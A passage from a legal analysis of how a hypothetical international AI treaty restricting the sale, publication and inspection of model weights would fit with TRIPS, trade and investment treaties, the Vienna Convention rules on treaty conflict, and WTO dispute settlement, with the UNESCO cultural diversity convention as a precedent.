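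TRIPS has no provision on compulsory licences for trade secrets. If a government made a foreign developer give its weights to a competitor, a panel would probably find a breach of Article 39, because hardly anything would remain of the protection the article promises. The panel would probably be more lenient if the recipient were a public laboratory that could not sell the model. In either case, the government could argue that it is free to order disclosure, since a legal order is not a dishonest commercial practice. The United States raised a related complaint in 2018 about Chinese rules on technology licences, but China amended the rules and the panel never issued a decision.

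If the weights contain parts of copyrighted works, as the Munich court held that OpenAI's models do, forced sharing could also infringe the rights of songwriters and publishers unconnected to the developer. A would have to justify the copying under Article 13, which allows copyright exceptions only in special cases that do not interfere with a work's normal exploitation.

Destroying weights is easier to reconcile with TRIPS, even though the owner loses more. No competitor learns the secret, any patents stay valid, and copyright does not include a right to keep a particular file. The owner can object that it has lost property, but that claim falls under national constitutions and investment treaties.

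### Public interest and security

Articles 7 and 8 set out the aims and principles of TRIPS. Under Article 7, intellectual property should contribute to innovation and to the "transfer and dissemination of technology", in a way that serves social and economic welfare. Article 8 allows measures to protect public health and to promote the public interest in vital sectors, but only if they are consistent with the rest of the agreement, so unlike GATT Article XX, it cannot excuse a breach. The plain packaging panels and the arbitrators in the Chinese case used both articles as guides to interpretation.

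Both sides can cite these articles. A can cite social welfare in support of inspections. C can reply that a ban on transfers prevents the dissemination of technology, although Article 7 is too general to give C a right to any particular model. If C is one of the least developed countries, it can also cite Article 66.2, which obliges developed members to encourage their companies to transfer technology to such countries. A could satisfy that duty by encouraging transfers of other technology.

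Article 73, the security exception that the panel applied in the Saudi broadcasting case, is as hard to use for a permanent rule as the GATT's security exception. A would hardly need Article 73 to ban transfers, or to require inspections with proper safeguards. It would need the exception to force companies to share weights with competitors, and it would also have to explain how giving the weights to more companies improved security.

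### Complaints without a breach

Even if A breaks no rule, C might bring a non-violation complaint under TRIPS. If C won, A would not have to withdraw the measure, but the two states would have to agree on an adjustment, usually compensation. TRIPS barred such complaints for its first five years, and WTO members then repeatedly extended a promise not to bring them. The promise lapsed on 30 March 2026, when the Yaoundé conference closed without renewing it, according to the WTO's *TRIPS Council considers technology transfer, digitalization and non-violation complaints*. An unfinished draft renewal went back to Geneva.

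Members disagree about what the lapse means. Gervais (2026), in *The TRIPS non-violation moratorium has expired*, writes that they now have a legal right to file these complaints, though he thinks one would be very difficult to win. South Centre's *Pending the Moratorium* (2026) argues that governments should firmly contest any suggestion that the complaints are available in the meantime. The United States wanted the moratorium to expire, while Colombia, fearing challenges to price controls for medicines, wanted to make it permanent.

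C would first have to identify the benefit it lost. TRIPS contains no tariff concessions, the usual basis for such a claim. It requires A to protect the intellectual property of C's nationals, and A's refusal to export weights does not reduce that protection. C might argue instead that A is impeding one of the agreement's objectives, the dissemination of technology, since the GATT article on these complaints mentions objectives as well as benefits.

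The measure must also be one that C could not reasonably have anticipated. *The Future of the TRIPS Agreement Non-Violation / Situation Complaint Moratorium* (2026) takes this test from a 1998 case about photographic film and doubts that price controls would meet it, because so many countries have them. Many countries have export controls too. Western governments had restricted sales of advanced computers for decades before they signed TRIPS in 1994, so C can hardly claim that restrictions on a powerful new technology were unforeseeable.

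A state whose company had been harmed by a badly run inspection would have a better case, because TRIPS does promise to protect secrets. Gervais considers the agreement's enforcement rules the most plausible ground for these complaints, and that ground would fit the case of a company that could not get a remedy for a leak. He also expects governments to threaten complaints in trade negotiations more than they file them.

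AI developers may face more legal risk in training models than in exporting weights. The Centre on Knowledge Governance's *The Moratorium the AI Industry Cannot Afford to Lose*, written before the moratorium lapsed, warned that governments could use such complaints against the copyright exceptions that developers rely on to train models. That would affect how a firm makes its weights, but not whether it may export them.

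### Source code and data transfers in trade agreements

Many recent trade agreements go further than TRIPS and forbid governments from demanding source code. The three versions of this ban that matter most for inspections differ in what they cover and what a regulator may still request.

| Agreement | What a government may not demand | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| USMCA, Article 19.16 (United States, Mexico, Canada) | Source code, or an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition of import, distribution, sale or use | A regulator or court may require it for a specific investigation, inspection or case, with safeguards against disclosure |
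| CPTPP, Article 14.17 (a Pacific pact that includes Japan and the United Kingdom) | Source code of mass-market software, on the same conditions | Software for critical infrastructure; changes to code that are needed to comply with the law |
| EU–UK trade agreement, Article 207 | Source code, whether or not as a condition of sale | Courts, competition authorities, and regulators protecting the safety of users online |

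Weights are probably not source code. Programmers write source code in a form that people can read and edit, while weights are numbers produced by training that nobody can read in that way. The USMCA defines an algorithm as a defined sequence of steps to solve a problem or obtain a result. A trained model could fit that description, but the agreement's source code article covers only algorithms "expressed in that source code", and developers keep the weights in a separate file. Inspectors who also wanted the training code would clearly be asking for source code.

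Newer agreements do not settle the question. Li and Tanita's *AI-Related Disciplines* (2025) counted 214 trade agreements with digital trade provisions by November 2023, but only five with provisions specifically on AI. None of the five defines AI, and their AI provisions mostly encourage cooperation.

If a tribunal did treat weights as source code, A could still inspect its own firm, because each of the three articles protects only source code owned by a person or firm of another party. If the owner were foreign, the USMCA's exception would be the most useful to A, but it covers a regulatory body "of a Party". An inspector from an international agency might not qualify, so A would do better to have its own regulator request access and bring the treaty's inspectors along. The word "specific" in the exception might also exclude routine inspections made without a particular suspicion. The European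 agreement's exception for users' safety online would be poorly suited to inspectors looking for a model that could help to make a pathogen, so A would have to rely on that agreement's general or security exceptions.

Opponents of these articles have had some success. Bot Populi argues that any ban on requiring source code disclosure would threaten the accountability of AI systems. The United States withdrew its support for such a ban in the WTO's e-commerce talks in October 2023, and the text negotiators settled on in July 2024 omits it.

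Another rule in the same agreements could affect the sale of weights more directly. USMCA Article 19.11 forbids parties from restricting electronic transfers of information across borders when a business needs them for its work, and CPTPP Article 14.11 is similar. A file of weights is information in the ordinary sense, so if A and C both belonged to one of these agreements, C could argue that a ban on sending the file breaks the rule, without having to show that weights are a good.

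A could answer that both articles allow restrictions for a legitimate public policy objective. But the conditions are much like those of the GATT's general exceptions, so C could again object that it had no way to qualify through equal safeguards. The security exceptions would serve A better. Both agreements let a party take measures that it "considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, and neither limits this to a closed list of circumstances, as GATT Article XXI does. A would probably not have to prove an emergency or a military buyer. It would still have to act in good faith, and a tribunal might doubt a security claim against a close ally.

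### Claims by investors

Investment treaties let foreign investors bring claims against the state where they invested for lost value, without waiting for their own government to act. The best-known case on intellectual property is *Philip Morris v. Uruguay*, which a tribunal decided in July 2016. Uruguay required health warnings to cover 80% of a cigarette pack and allowed only one variant of each brand. Philip Morris had to withdraw seven of its thirteen variants. It claimed under a treaty between Switzerland and Uruguay that the state had expropriated its trademarks and treated it unfairly.

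The tribunal rejected the claims and ordered the company to pay $7 million towards Uruguay's costs. It held that a trademark gives its owner a right to exclude others, but that regulation can limit the owner's own use. It also found no expropriation, because the business had kept enough of its value and Uruguay had used its ordinary power to protect public health. One arbitrator partly dissented because he considered the limit on variants arbitrary. In *Public Health, Intellectual Property, and the Trade and Investment Law Challenges*, Zhou and Liberman regard this case and the Australian one as victories for public health under intellectual property agreements generally.

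Few parties could bring such a claim over the example clause. A's own firm is not a foreign investor in A, and the would-be buyer in C has not invested there. A company from C that owns a laboratory in A could bring one, but despite the ban on sales it could still serve domestic customers and offer remote access worldwide. Under the reasoning in the Uruguayan case, that remaining business is probably valuable enough to defeat a claim of expropriation. The company would have a stronger case if A had attracted its investment by promising that it could export its models without restriction, because tribunals often protect an investor that relied on a specific promise.

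A leak during an inspection could destroy much more value than the ban on sales, and the company might then argue that A had failed to protect its investment. The company would have its strongest claim if A forced it to destroy the weights, since it would lose the whole asset. A could answer that it acted against a real danger and treated all owners alike, which tribunals sometimes accept as a reason not to award compensation. That defence would depend heavily on the evidence about the particular model. It would also matter whether the company had trained the model before or after A joined the treaty.

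### The result for sale, remote access, publication and inspection

TRIPS does not prevent A from forbidding the sale of weights to the buyer in C. The rulings on trademarks strongly support this conclusion, and the 2025 award weakens it only for measures that interfere with patent licences or with courts abroad. If a trade agreement between A and C has a rule on data transfers, C should rely on that rule rather than on TRIPS.

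TRIPS gives customers in C no right to remote access, because it protects owners of technology, not users. If A went beyond the example clause and cut off the service, a foreign owner of the model could complain of lost revenue, but that complaint would be a matter for an investment treaty.

The ban on publication is also compatible with TRIPS. Publishing weights is a way of using them, and the agreement gives owners no general right to use their weights. The ban also preserves the secrecy that the owner's strongest legal protection depends on.

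Inspection carries the most legal risk of the four under intellectual property law. A is probably allowed to require it, but the example clause does not protect against leaks. If a foreign owner's weights leaked through an inspector and the owner had no remedy, A would probably have breached Article 39.

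## Which treaty prevails in a conflict, and who would decide

If A's ban on selling weights to C breaches the GATT and no exception excuses it, A's only remaining argument is that the AI treaty overrides the WTO agreements because A signed it later. This may succeed against B, which also joined the AI treaty, but it almost certainly fails against C, which did not. The outcome also depends on who hears the case, because a WTO panel would probably not accept the AI treaty as a defence even against B.

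### Two meanings of conflict

Lawyers define a treaty conflict either narrowly or widely. Under the narrow definition, which the British lawyer Wilfred Jenks set out in 1953, two treaties conflict only if a state cannot obey both. Under the wide definition, they also conflict if one permits what the other forbids. WTO panels have used both definitions when two WTO agreements seemed to clash. A 1997 panel on European banana imports used the wide definition, and a 1998 panel on Indonesia's car industry used the narrow one.

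The example clause's ban on sales conflicts with the GATT under either definition. The clause requires A to stop the sale to C, and Article XI:1 prohibits A from stopping it, so A must break one of them. The conflict would disappear only if a GATT exception covered the ban, because the GATT would then allow what the AI treaty requires.

The choice of definition matters if the treaty is weaker and merely allows parties to ban transfers to non-parties. A could then obey both treaties by never using the permission. On the narrow definition, there is therefore no conflict, so Article XI:1 applies in full and A cannot rely on the permission. On the wide definition, the treaties do conflict, and A can at least ask which one has priority. The same problem arises with the licence that the example clause requires for transfers to B. A could satisfy both treaties by granting every application, so a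 power to refuse conflicts with the GATT only on the wide definition.

The wide definition seems more sensible, since governments are unlikely to negotiate a right they could never use. But a panel might prefer the narrow one, because panels usually presume that states meant all their promises to apply together. Drafters can avoid this uncertainty by requiring the ban, as the example clause does, but then A has no way to keep its promise to C.

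### Which treaty comes first

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, adopted in 1969, sets the general rules on priority between treaties. LegaCarta's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a guide from the International Trade Centre, describes the Convention as a codification of customary law, which also binds states that have not joined the Convention, such as the United States. According to *Article 30. Application of successive treaties relating to the same subject matter*, a legal commentary, these conflicts are hard to resolve because international law, unlike domestic law, has no central legislator and no comprehensive ranking of its rules. The Convention therefore mostly determines which duties each pair of states owes each other.

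Article 30 applies to successive treaties "relating to the same subject-matter". C could object that the GATT is about trade and the AI treaty is about safety. The better reading is probably that two treaties share a subject if they impose opposite obligations on a state for the same shipment, because otherwise the article would cover few real conflicts. Article 30 is subject to Article 103 of the UN Charter, which would matter if the Security Council ordered the ban.

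Under Article 30(2), if a treaty specifies that it is subject to another treaty, the other treaty prevails. An AI treaty that was subject to the WTO agreements would therefore give A no defence if B challenged a refused licence or C challenged the ban on sales. The example clause has no such wording. Roessler, a former head of the GATT's legal office, points out that many WTO provisions also make WTO obligations subject to rights that members keep under other agreements. GATT Article XX(h), for instance, makes an exception for obligations under certain commodity agreements. None of these provisions mentions AI.

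Under Article 30(3) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, if every party to an earlier treaty has joined a later one, the earlier treaty applies only as far as it is compatible with the later one. If all 166 WTO members joined the AI treaty, it would therefore prevail over conflicting WTO rules between any two of them. But an AI treaty is unlikely to start with every WTO member as a party.

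Article 30(4) covers the more likely case, in which only some members of the earlier treaty join the later one. Suppose A and B belong to both the WTO agreement and the AI treaty, while C belongs only to the WTO agreement. Between A and B, the later treaty prevails, as it would under Article 30(3). If A refused a licence for a sale to B, B could not object that the GATT forbids discretionary licences. Between A and C, the WTO agreement applies because both have joined it, so A still owes C everything it owed before signing the AI treaty.

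A can therefore be liable whichever treaty it obeys, because blocking the sale breaks its duty to C and allowing it breaks its duty to B. Article 30(5) expressly leaves open a state's responsibility for applying a treaty that is incompatible with its obligations to another state. A and B cannot remove A's responsibility to C by agreeing, without C's consent, that the AI treaty prevails.

### What A and B can change without C

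Under Article 34, a treaty creates no obligations or rights for a third state without its consent. Article 35 requires a third state to accept an obligation expressly and in writing. B consented by joining the AI treaty, so neither article protects it. C has not accepted any obligation under the AI treaty, so it keeps its GATT rights. Article 38 allows a treaty rule to bind non-parties once it has become custom, but no rule on exporting AI models is close to becoming custom.

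The annotated draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It would allow far-reaching action against non-parties. Parties could still take "Protective Actions" against a state that has withdrawn if credible evidence indicated that it was trying to develop superintelligent AI. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, parties can promise each other to act against such a state, but the promise does not excuse breaking a duty they owe it. They would have a somewhat better case against a state that had withdrawn than against one that never joined, because the withdrawn state once consented to these terms. It is doubtful how long that consent would last after withdrawal.

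Article 41 lets some parties to a multilateral treaty change it among themselves if the treaty provides for such changes. They may also do so if the treaty does not prohibit the change and the change neither affects the other parties' rights nor defeats the purpose of the treaty as a whole. A and B could argue that they have changed Article XI:1 between themselves, so that each may license exports of weights to the other. This would leave C's trade with A unchanged. The ban on sales to C, however, fails the test because it takes away one of C's rights.

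Article 31(3)(c) requires anyone interpreting a treaty to consider relevant rules of international law that apply "in the relations between the parties". If "the parties" means the two states in the dispute, a panel could read the GATT in the light of the AI treaty when B complains against A. If it means all WTO members, as the panel in *EC – Biotech* held, a panel could not use the AI treaty this way until every member had joined it. Neither reading helps A against C. At most, A could submit the treaty as evidence that many governments consider the weights dangerous.

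### Clauses on other treaties

Negotiators often include a clause on how their treaty relates to others. The table shows how the four main types of clause would apply, under the Vienna Convention, to the ban on sales and the licence requirement.

| Type of clause | Typical content | Between A and B | Between A and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yielding | The AI treaty does not affect rights and duties under the WTO agreements | WTO law prevails | WTO law prevails, and A may allow the sale without breaking the AI treaty |
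| Prevailing | The AI treaty prevails over any inconsistent agreement | The AI treaty prevails | WTO law applies, because C has not agreed to the clause |
| Conditional | WTO rights stand unless their exercise would cause serious harm | The answer depends on proof of harm | WTO law applies |
| Mutually supportive | The treaties support each other and neither ranks above the other | An interpreter must try to reconcile them | WTO law applies |

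Article 22 of the Biodiversity Convention is a conditional clause, and Article 20 of UNESCO's cultural diversity convention relies partly on mutual support. Only a yielding clause keeps A from being liable to either B or C, but it gives up the ban wherever the ban breaches WTO law. A mutually supportive clause may be the easiest to agree on, since nobody has to admit that the treaties might conflict, but it gives little guidance if they do.

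The best-known clause giving one treaty priority over another was Article 104 of the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which Canada, Mexico and the United States applied from 1994. It listed environmental agreements on endangered species, the ozone layer and hazardous waste, and specific trade obligations in those agreements prevailed over NAFTA if the two were inconsistent. If a government had several equally effective and reasonably available ways to comply, it had to choose the one least inconsistent with NAFTA. Because the clause referred to obligations, it probably would not have protected a trade ban that an environmental agreement allowed but did not require.

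NAFTA's successor, the USMCA, has a similar clause in Article 1.3. It lists seven agreements, including those on endangered species and the ozone layer, but leaves out the convention on hazardous waste, which the United States never ratified. The wording is also weaker. It lets the parties comply with the listed agreements despite their trade duties, provided that a measure's primary purpose is not to restrict trade in disguise, but it does not declare that those agreements prevail.

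Such a clause is more useful in the trade agreement than in the environmental one, because there it binds the states that might bring a trade complaint. If A and C both belonged to the USMCA and added the AI treaty to its list, C could no longer use the agreement's rule on data transfers against a measure that the treaty required. C could still bring its GATT complaint at the WTO, which has no such list.

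### Why WTO panels apply WTO law

No court has a general power to decide which treaty prevails. The International Court of Justice can hear the dispute only if both states consent, and the example clause does not set up a tribunal. But WTO members have accepted the jurisdiction of WTO panels in advance. Under the WTO's Dispute Settlement Understanding (DSU), they must use its procedure when they seek redress for a breach of WTO rules, so C would take its complaint to a WTO panel.

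In the dispute that led to *Mexico – Soft Drinks* (2006), Mexico believed that the United States was breaking NAFTA by keeping out Mexican sugar and had blocked a NAFTA panel by refusing to nominate members. Mexico then taxed soft drinks made with sweeteners other than cane sugar, which mainly hurt American corn syrup. According to the US trade representative's summary, *Tax Measures on Soft Drinks and Other Beverages*, a WTO panel found that the taxes broke the GATT's rules on equal treatment of imports. Mexico did not appeal that finding, but argued that the panel should have declined the case because only a NAFTA panel could resolve the whole dispute.

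The WTO Appellate Body held that a panel with jurisdiction must use it, because a member that believes another has broken WTO rules is entitled to a ruling. It left some room for exceptions, and expressed no view on what would happen if a NAFTA panel had already decided the same dispute or if a party had invoked the NAFTA clause confining a dispute to one forum.

Mexico also relied on GATT Article XX(d), which excuses measures necessary to secure compliance with "laws or regulations". It argued that NAFTA was such a law and that the taxes were meant to make the United States obey it. The Appellate Body held that the phrase means the domestic law of the state that invokes the exception, so it does not include another state's treaty obligations. Mexico's reading would have required WTO panels to decide whether the United States had broken NAFTA, and the Appellate Body saw no basis for them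 to judge disputes outside the WTO agreements.

The ruling helps A in one respect, because the Appellate Body counts treaty rules as domestic law if a state has incorporated them or they take direct effect in its legal system. If the AI treaty required companies to store weights securely and A made that duty part of its own law, A could invoke Article XX(d) to defend export controls that enforced it. But the example clause has no storage duty, and the ban on sales could not itself serve as that law, just as it could not under the similar GATS exception.

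It is less clear whether the ruling excludes every use of another treaty as a defence. Mexico wanted the panel to find that the United States had broken NAFTA, whereas A would ask a panel only to recognise that another treaty binds A. A 2006 post on a trade law blog, *soda pop*, read the ruling as excluding even this more modest argument, because panels may not assess a non-WTO rule to determine how it relates to WTO law. Celis Salazar, in *Can WTO Members Rely on Non-WTO Law to Justify a Violation*, warned that the issue could become sensitive when WTO law conflicts with environmental or human rights law. A conflict with a treaty meant to prevent an AI catastrophe would be at least as sensitive.

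### A treaty that permits what the WTO forbids

*Peru – Agricultural Products* (2015) is closer to the example clause, because Peru relied on a treaty that seemed to permit its measure. Peru adjusted its tariffs on milk, maize, rice and sugar every two weeks based on past world prices. Under the WTO's Agreement on Agriculture, members "shall not maintain" variable levies of that kind. But Peru and Guatemala had signed a free trade agreement in December 2011 under which Peru "may maintain" its system. Guatemala complained to the WTO anyway. Shaffer and Winters (2017) rank the case among the most important at the WTO in recent years.

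Peru argued that, under Article 31(3) of the Vienna Convention, the panel should have interpreted the WTO rules in the light of the free trade agreement. The WTO Appellate Body answered that interpretation cannot turn "shall not maintain" into "may maintain". It said that interpretation must seek the common intention of all the treaty's parties, and that under Peru's approach the same WTO rule could mean different things for different members. It also found that the free trade agreement was not "relevant" to the question before the panel, because the agreement did not help to decide whether Peru's tariffs were variable levies.

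Peru's case had other weaknesses. Peru had not ratified the free trade agreement, which was not in force. One provision of the agreement confirmed the parties' existing WTO rights and obligations, which was hard to reconcile with another that gave the agreement priority over WTO law in the event of any inconsistency. The Appellate Body found it unclear whether the agreement allowed Peru to keep a system that broke WTO rules. An AI treaty that included both kinds of provision would create the same difficulty.

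The Appellate Body also considered Article 41 of the Vienna Convention, although it had already found other grounds to reject Peru's argument. It held that the WTO's own provisions on amendments, waivers and regional trade agreements prevail over Article 41. Members that agree among themselves to depart from the rules on goods usually rely on GATT Article XXIV, which permits free trade areas. A and B could not rely on it, because it covers agreements that make trade easier among their members without raising barriers to other countries, whereas the AI treaty restricts exports to both B and C.

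A may therefore win under the Vienna Convention and still lose at the WTO. Suppose A refused an export licence and B challenged the refusal at the WTO. Under Article 30(4), the AI treaty prevails between them, but a panel that followed the Peruvian ruling would judge the refusal under the GATT alone. B is unlikely to bring such a case while it supports the treaty, though a later government might. If the AI treaty had its own tribunal, the tribunal would presumably rule for A. Brazil faced conflicting rulings of this kind over retreaded tyres, when it complied with a MERCOSUR decision and then lost at the WTO.

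Lawyers disagreed about Article 41 before and after the appeal. *Waiving WTO Rights in an FTA* (2014), a blog post on the panel's report, argued that the article remained available even though the WTO has special procedures for amendments and waivers. It cited rulings on clove cigarettes and tuna, in which the Appellate Body took account of less formal decisions by members despite the WTO's formal procedure for official interpretations. The analogy is imperfect because those decisions clarified rules rather than changing them. *Peru--Agricultural Products* (2015), a later post, would have rejected Peru's argument under Article 41 itself, on the ground that the WTO's amendment rules implicitly prohibit other ways of changing the agreements, so a change between only some members fails the article's own test. That reasoning seems sounder because it reaches the same result without creating a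 conflict between WTO law and the Vienna Convention.

### Whether another treaty can serve as a defence

The trade law scholar Joost Pauwelyn would give other treaties a larger role. He accepts that panels may hear only claims under the WTO agreements, but he argues that the law they apply to those claims includes any other treaty that binds both sides. He thinks a panel should accept such a treaty as a defence if it prevails under the ordinary rules on conflict. According to the post on the Peruvian ruling, the Appellate Body seemed to have rejected this argument.

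The trade law scholar Joel Trachtman argues that panels can apply only WTO law. Under the WTO's Dispute Settlement Understanding, panels must examine complaints in the light of the WTO agreements and may not add to or diminish members' rights and obligations. In his view, a panel may use other treaties to interpret a WTO rule but not to displace it. Roessler reaches a similar conclusion and leaves it to the members to decide whether another agreement should become part of WTO law. Shaffer and Winters take a middle position. They would accept a clear change to WTO duties as a defence if the disputing states had made it in a free trade agreement that satisfied Article XXIV of the GATT.

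The rulings support Trachtman's position, but they do not fully settle the question. *Mexico – Soft Drinks* did not decide what might legally bar a case, and the agreement between Peru and Guatemala was not in force. Pauwelyn has a strong point about fairness, because Guatemala won at the WTO against a system that it had agreed Peru could keep. Trachtman's position protects the other members, which had no say in that agreement and might trade on different terms because of it.

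None of these arguments would help A against C. Pauwelyn's defence requires a treaty that binds both sides, and C never joined the AI treaty. The middle position applies only to free trade agreements, and the AI treaty is not one. The debate matters only for disputes between parties to the AI treaty, for example if B wanted to leave but still had to give notice.

### Appeals in late 2026

A panel report becomes binding when WTO members adopt it, and an appeal postpones adoption until the Appellate Body has ruled. The Appellate Body cannot rule because the United States blocks new appointments. The United States believes the body created rights and obligations that members had not agreed to. According to the EU diplomatic service's *EU Statements at the Regular Dispute Settlement Meeting, 23 June 2026* (2026), members have had no guaranteed access to binding two-stage dispute settlement since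 11 December 2019.

The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) records the latest attempt to start filling the vacancies on the Appellate Body. On 24 November 2026, Colombia made the proposal for the 102nd time, speaking for 132 members, and the United States again refused. The United States had told members in October that it had found 56 examples of the Appellate Body exceeding its role between 2000 and 2019. Members are also discussing reforms, including whether to make panel reports final.

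A losing state can still stop a WTO ruling from taking effect by appealing "into the void", that is, to the WTO's non-functioning Appellate Body, as Indonesia did over nickel ore. The WTO's director of legal affairs counted 25 such appeals, four of them in the past year, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026). One came from the United States. *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026) reported that the country appealed the panel ruling on its clean energy tax credits on 24 February, the same day it blocked appointments to the Appellate Body for the 95th time.

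WTO Director-General Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala rejects the claim that the dispute system no longer works. The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026) cites WTO data showing 55 new cases since the paralysis began. Many losing states also choose not to appeal so that the ruling can take effect.

In 2020, some WTO members set up a substitute for the Appellate Body, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA), under the DSU's arbitration article. Three arbitrators from a standing pool of ten hear each appeal, and participants promise not to take disputes with each other to the Appellate Body while it is unable to hear them. The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* puts the membership at 62, covering 60.4% of world trade. Participants include China, Japan, Brazil, the United Kingdom and the European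 Union. The WTO's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal* reported in March 2026 that arbitrators had resolved two appeals. One was in the patent dispute between the European Union and China.

Whether C could get a binding ruling therefore depends on which countries A and C are. If A were China and C were Brazil, which have both joined the arrangement, the loser could appeal only to the arbitrators. If A were the United States, which has not joined, it could block an adverse ruling indefinitely. C might also be outside the arrangement, as Indonesia is, although Okonjo-Iweala has urged it to join.

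### What C could obtain

C would first have to hold consultations with A and could then request a panel. A could block the request once. For example, Exame's *EUA bloqueiam na OMC pedido do Brasil contra tarifas de até 37,5%* (2026) reports that on 24 November the United States blocked Brazil's request for a panel on American tariffs, but that the panel will be set up automatically if Brazil asks again on 17 December.

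If C won, the panel would recommend that A bring its measure into line with the GATT, as the Appellate Body did in the soft drinks case. A panel cannot annul the AI treaty or order a company to sell its weights. A could comply by licensing the sale, which would break the treaty, or by persuading the other parties to amend the clause. If A did neither within a reasonable time, C could negotiate for compensation. If they could not agree, C could ask for permission to retaliate by withdrawing trade benefits equal in value to its loss. According to the WTO, its members have authorised the European Union to take countermeasures against the United States over olives.

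C's loss would be hard to calculate because the weights of a leading closed model have no established market price. A small country's tariffs may also hurt its own consumers more than they hurt A. Antigua faced this problem after it won the betting case. In 2007 arbitrators allowed it to suspend up to $21 million a year of its intellectual property obligations to the United States, a right it has apparently never used. C could ask for the same right against A's software and AI companies. C's firms could then copy protected code without breaking C's law, but they still wouldn't have the weights.

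If A appealed into the void, C could not get permission to retaliate. Under *Mexico – Soft Drinks*, members may not take countermeasures based on their own finding that another member has broken the rules. The European Union and Brazil have nevertheless passed laws that let them retaliate when an opponent appeals into the void. A would have reason to fear such a law in a market as large as the European Union, but much less reason to fear one in a small country that buys little from A.

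## What the cultural diversity convention shows

States have already tried to use a separate treaty to exempt a sensitive product from ordinary trade rules, as an AI treaty would. UNESCO's *Convention on the Protection and Promotion of the Diversity of Cultural Expressions* (2005) affirms that states may support and protect their own films, books, music and broadcasting. It also contains the best-known mutually supportive clause, which is meant to put the convention and the WTO agreements on an equal footing. China later cited the convention in a WTO case and lost.

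### A counterweight to the WTO

The dispute over culture and trade is older than the WTO. After the First World War, several European countries made cinemas reserve part of their screen time for domestic films because they feared competition from Hollywood. The GATT has allowed such screen quotas since 1947. In the negotiations that ended in 1994 and created the WTO, France and Canada asked for special treatment for film and broadcasting services. The United States firmly opposed this, and the GATS covers these services like any others. Governments could still protect these services by making no commitments on them, and most did. By January 2009, only 30 WTO members had made any commitments on audiovisual services.

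Governments had no such choice with goods. Canada banned imports of foreign magazines reissued with advertising aimed at Canadians, and taxed the advertising in such editions at 80%. A WTO panel ruled against both measures in 1997, rejecting Canada's argument that Canadian and American magazines were different products because their content differed. Canada also lost on appeal.

Canada and France then led an effort to create a counterweight outside the WTO. They chose UNESCO, the United Nations organisation for education, science and culture, partly because the United States had left it. The United States rejoined in 2003, as negotiations on the convention began. It considered the project protectionist and argued that repressive governments could use it to silence minorities. Before the final vote, Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice wrote to other governments that the text "invites abuse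 by forces opposed to freedom of expression and free trade".

UNESCO adopted the convention on 20 October 2005 by 148 votes to 2. The United States and Israel voted against it, and Australia, Honduras, Liberia and Nicaragua abstained. It entered into force in March 2007 and now has just over 150 parties, including China and the European Union, but the United States has never joined.

### What Article 20 does

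The negotiators argued most about how the convention would relate to other treaties. Independent experts finished the first draft in July 2004 and included two options. The first preserved states' rights and duties under existing treaties unless exercising them would seriously damage or threaten cultural diversity, much as in the Biodiversity Convention. The second preserved them unconditionally. Most governments wanted the convention to rank equally with trade agreements, while the United States, Japan, India and others questioned whether it needed any clause on the subject. The compromise became Article 20, and the United States formally recorded its opposition.

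The first paragraph of Article 20 requires parties to perform the convention and all their other treaties in good faith. "Without subordinating this Convention to any other treaty", they must make the treaties support each other, and they must take the convention into account when they interpret other treaties or conclude new ones. The second paragraph bars reading the convention as "modifying rights and obligations" that the parties have under their other treaties.

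Supporters reconcile the two paragraphs of Article 20 by separating a treaty's rank from its effects. They read the convention as equal to the WTO agreements but not as changing them. On this reading, parties should interpret open WTO terms, such as "public morals", with cultural diversity in mind, while the second paragraph leaves clear WTO duties unchanged. Critics reply that equal rank means little if the other treaty prevails in every real conflict, and they regard Article 20 as a clause that yields to other treaties despite its first paragraph. For example, if a party had promised under the GATS to admit foreign broadcasters and then shut them out to protect its culture, the second paragraph would preserve the promise.

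The critics seem right about direct conflicts, but the first paragraph can still influence how parties interpret open-ended terms and what they promise in later agreements. Direct conflicts are rare because the convention permits much more than it requires. Article 6 lists measures that a party "may" take, such as subsidies, public broadcasting and rules on language, and Article 8 lets parties protect cultural expressions at risk of extinction. A government can comply with both the convention and WTO law by not taking a permitted measure that would break a trade rule. Article 16 may be an exception because it obliges developed countries to give preferential treatment to artists and to cultural goods and services from developing countries. This could breach the most-favoured-nation rule where no WTO exception allows the preference.

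Article 21 requires parties to promote the convention's aims in other international forums and to consult each other for that purpose. A party negotiating a trade agreement should therefore try to protect the freedom to set cultural policy. Some trade agreements now refer to the convention. But Article 21 does not require the party to succeed, and it does not bind non-parties such as the United States.

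UNESCO's convention also created no body that could issue a binding ruling to compete with a WTO panel's. Under Article 25, parties to a dispute negotiate, may seek mediation, and can then ask for conciliation, unless the other side opted out of conciliation when it joined. They must consider the conciliators' proposal in good faith but need not accept it.

### China's rules on books, films and music

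The WTO case *China – Publications* (2009) arose from an American complaint about who could import and distribute cultural products in China. Chinese rules barred companies with foreign investors from importing books, newspapers, films, DVDs and recorded music, and reserved that business largely for state-owned companies. Companies with foreign investors also could not sell imported reading materials wholesale or distribute music electronically, and they could distribute DVDs only in joint ventures with a Chinese majority partner. The United States did not challenge China's right to inspect imported works and keep out the ones it prohibited.

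The import rules broke China's promise, made when it joined the WTO, to let all enterprises in China import and export goods. ASIL points out that such promises go beyond the duties of the WTO's original members, so this part of the ruling is a weak precedent for most other states. The panel also found that China had broken ordinary WTO rules. For example, China broke the GATT's rule on equal treatment of imports by allowing imported newspapers to reach readers only by subscription.

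China argued that its film rules regulated content and services, not goods. The Appellate Body saw no clear division between content and goods, because content and the object that carries it can together form a good. China's customs tariff listed developed cinema film as a good. State A would probably get the same answer if it argued that a ban on shipping a drive containing model weights regulated only the information on the drive.

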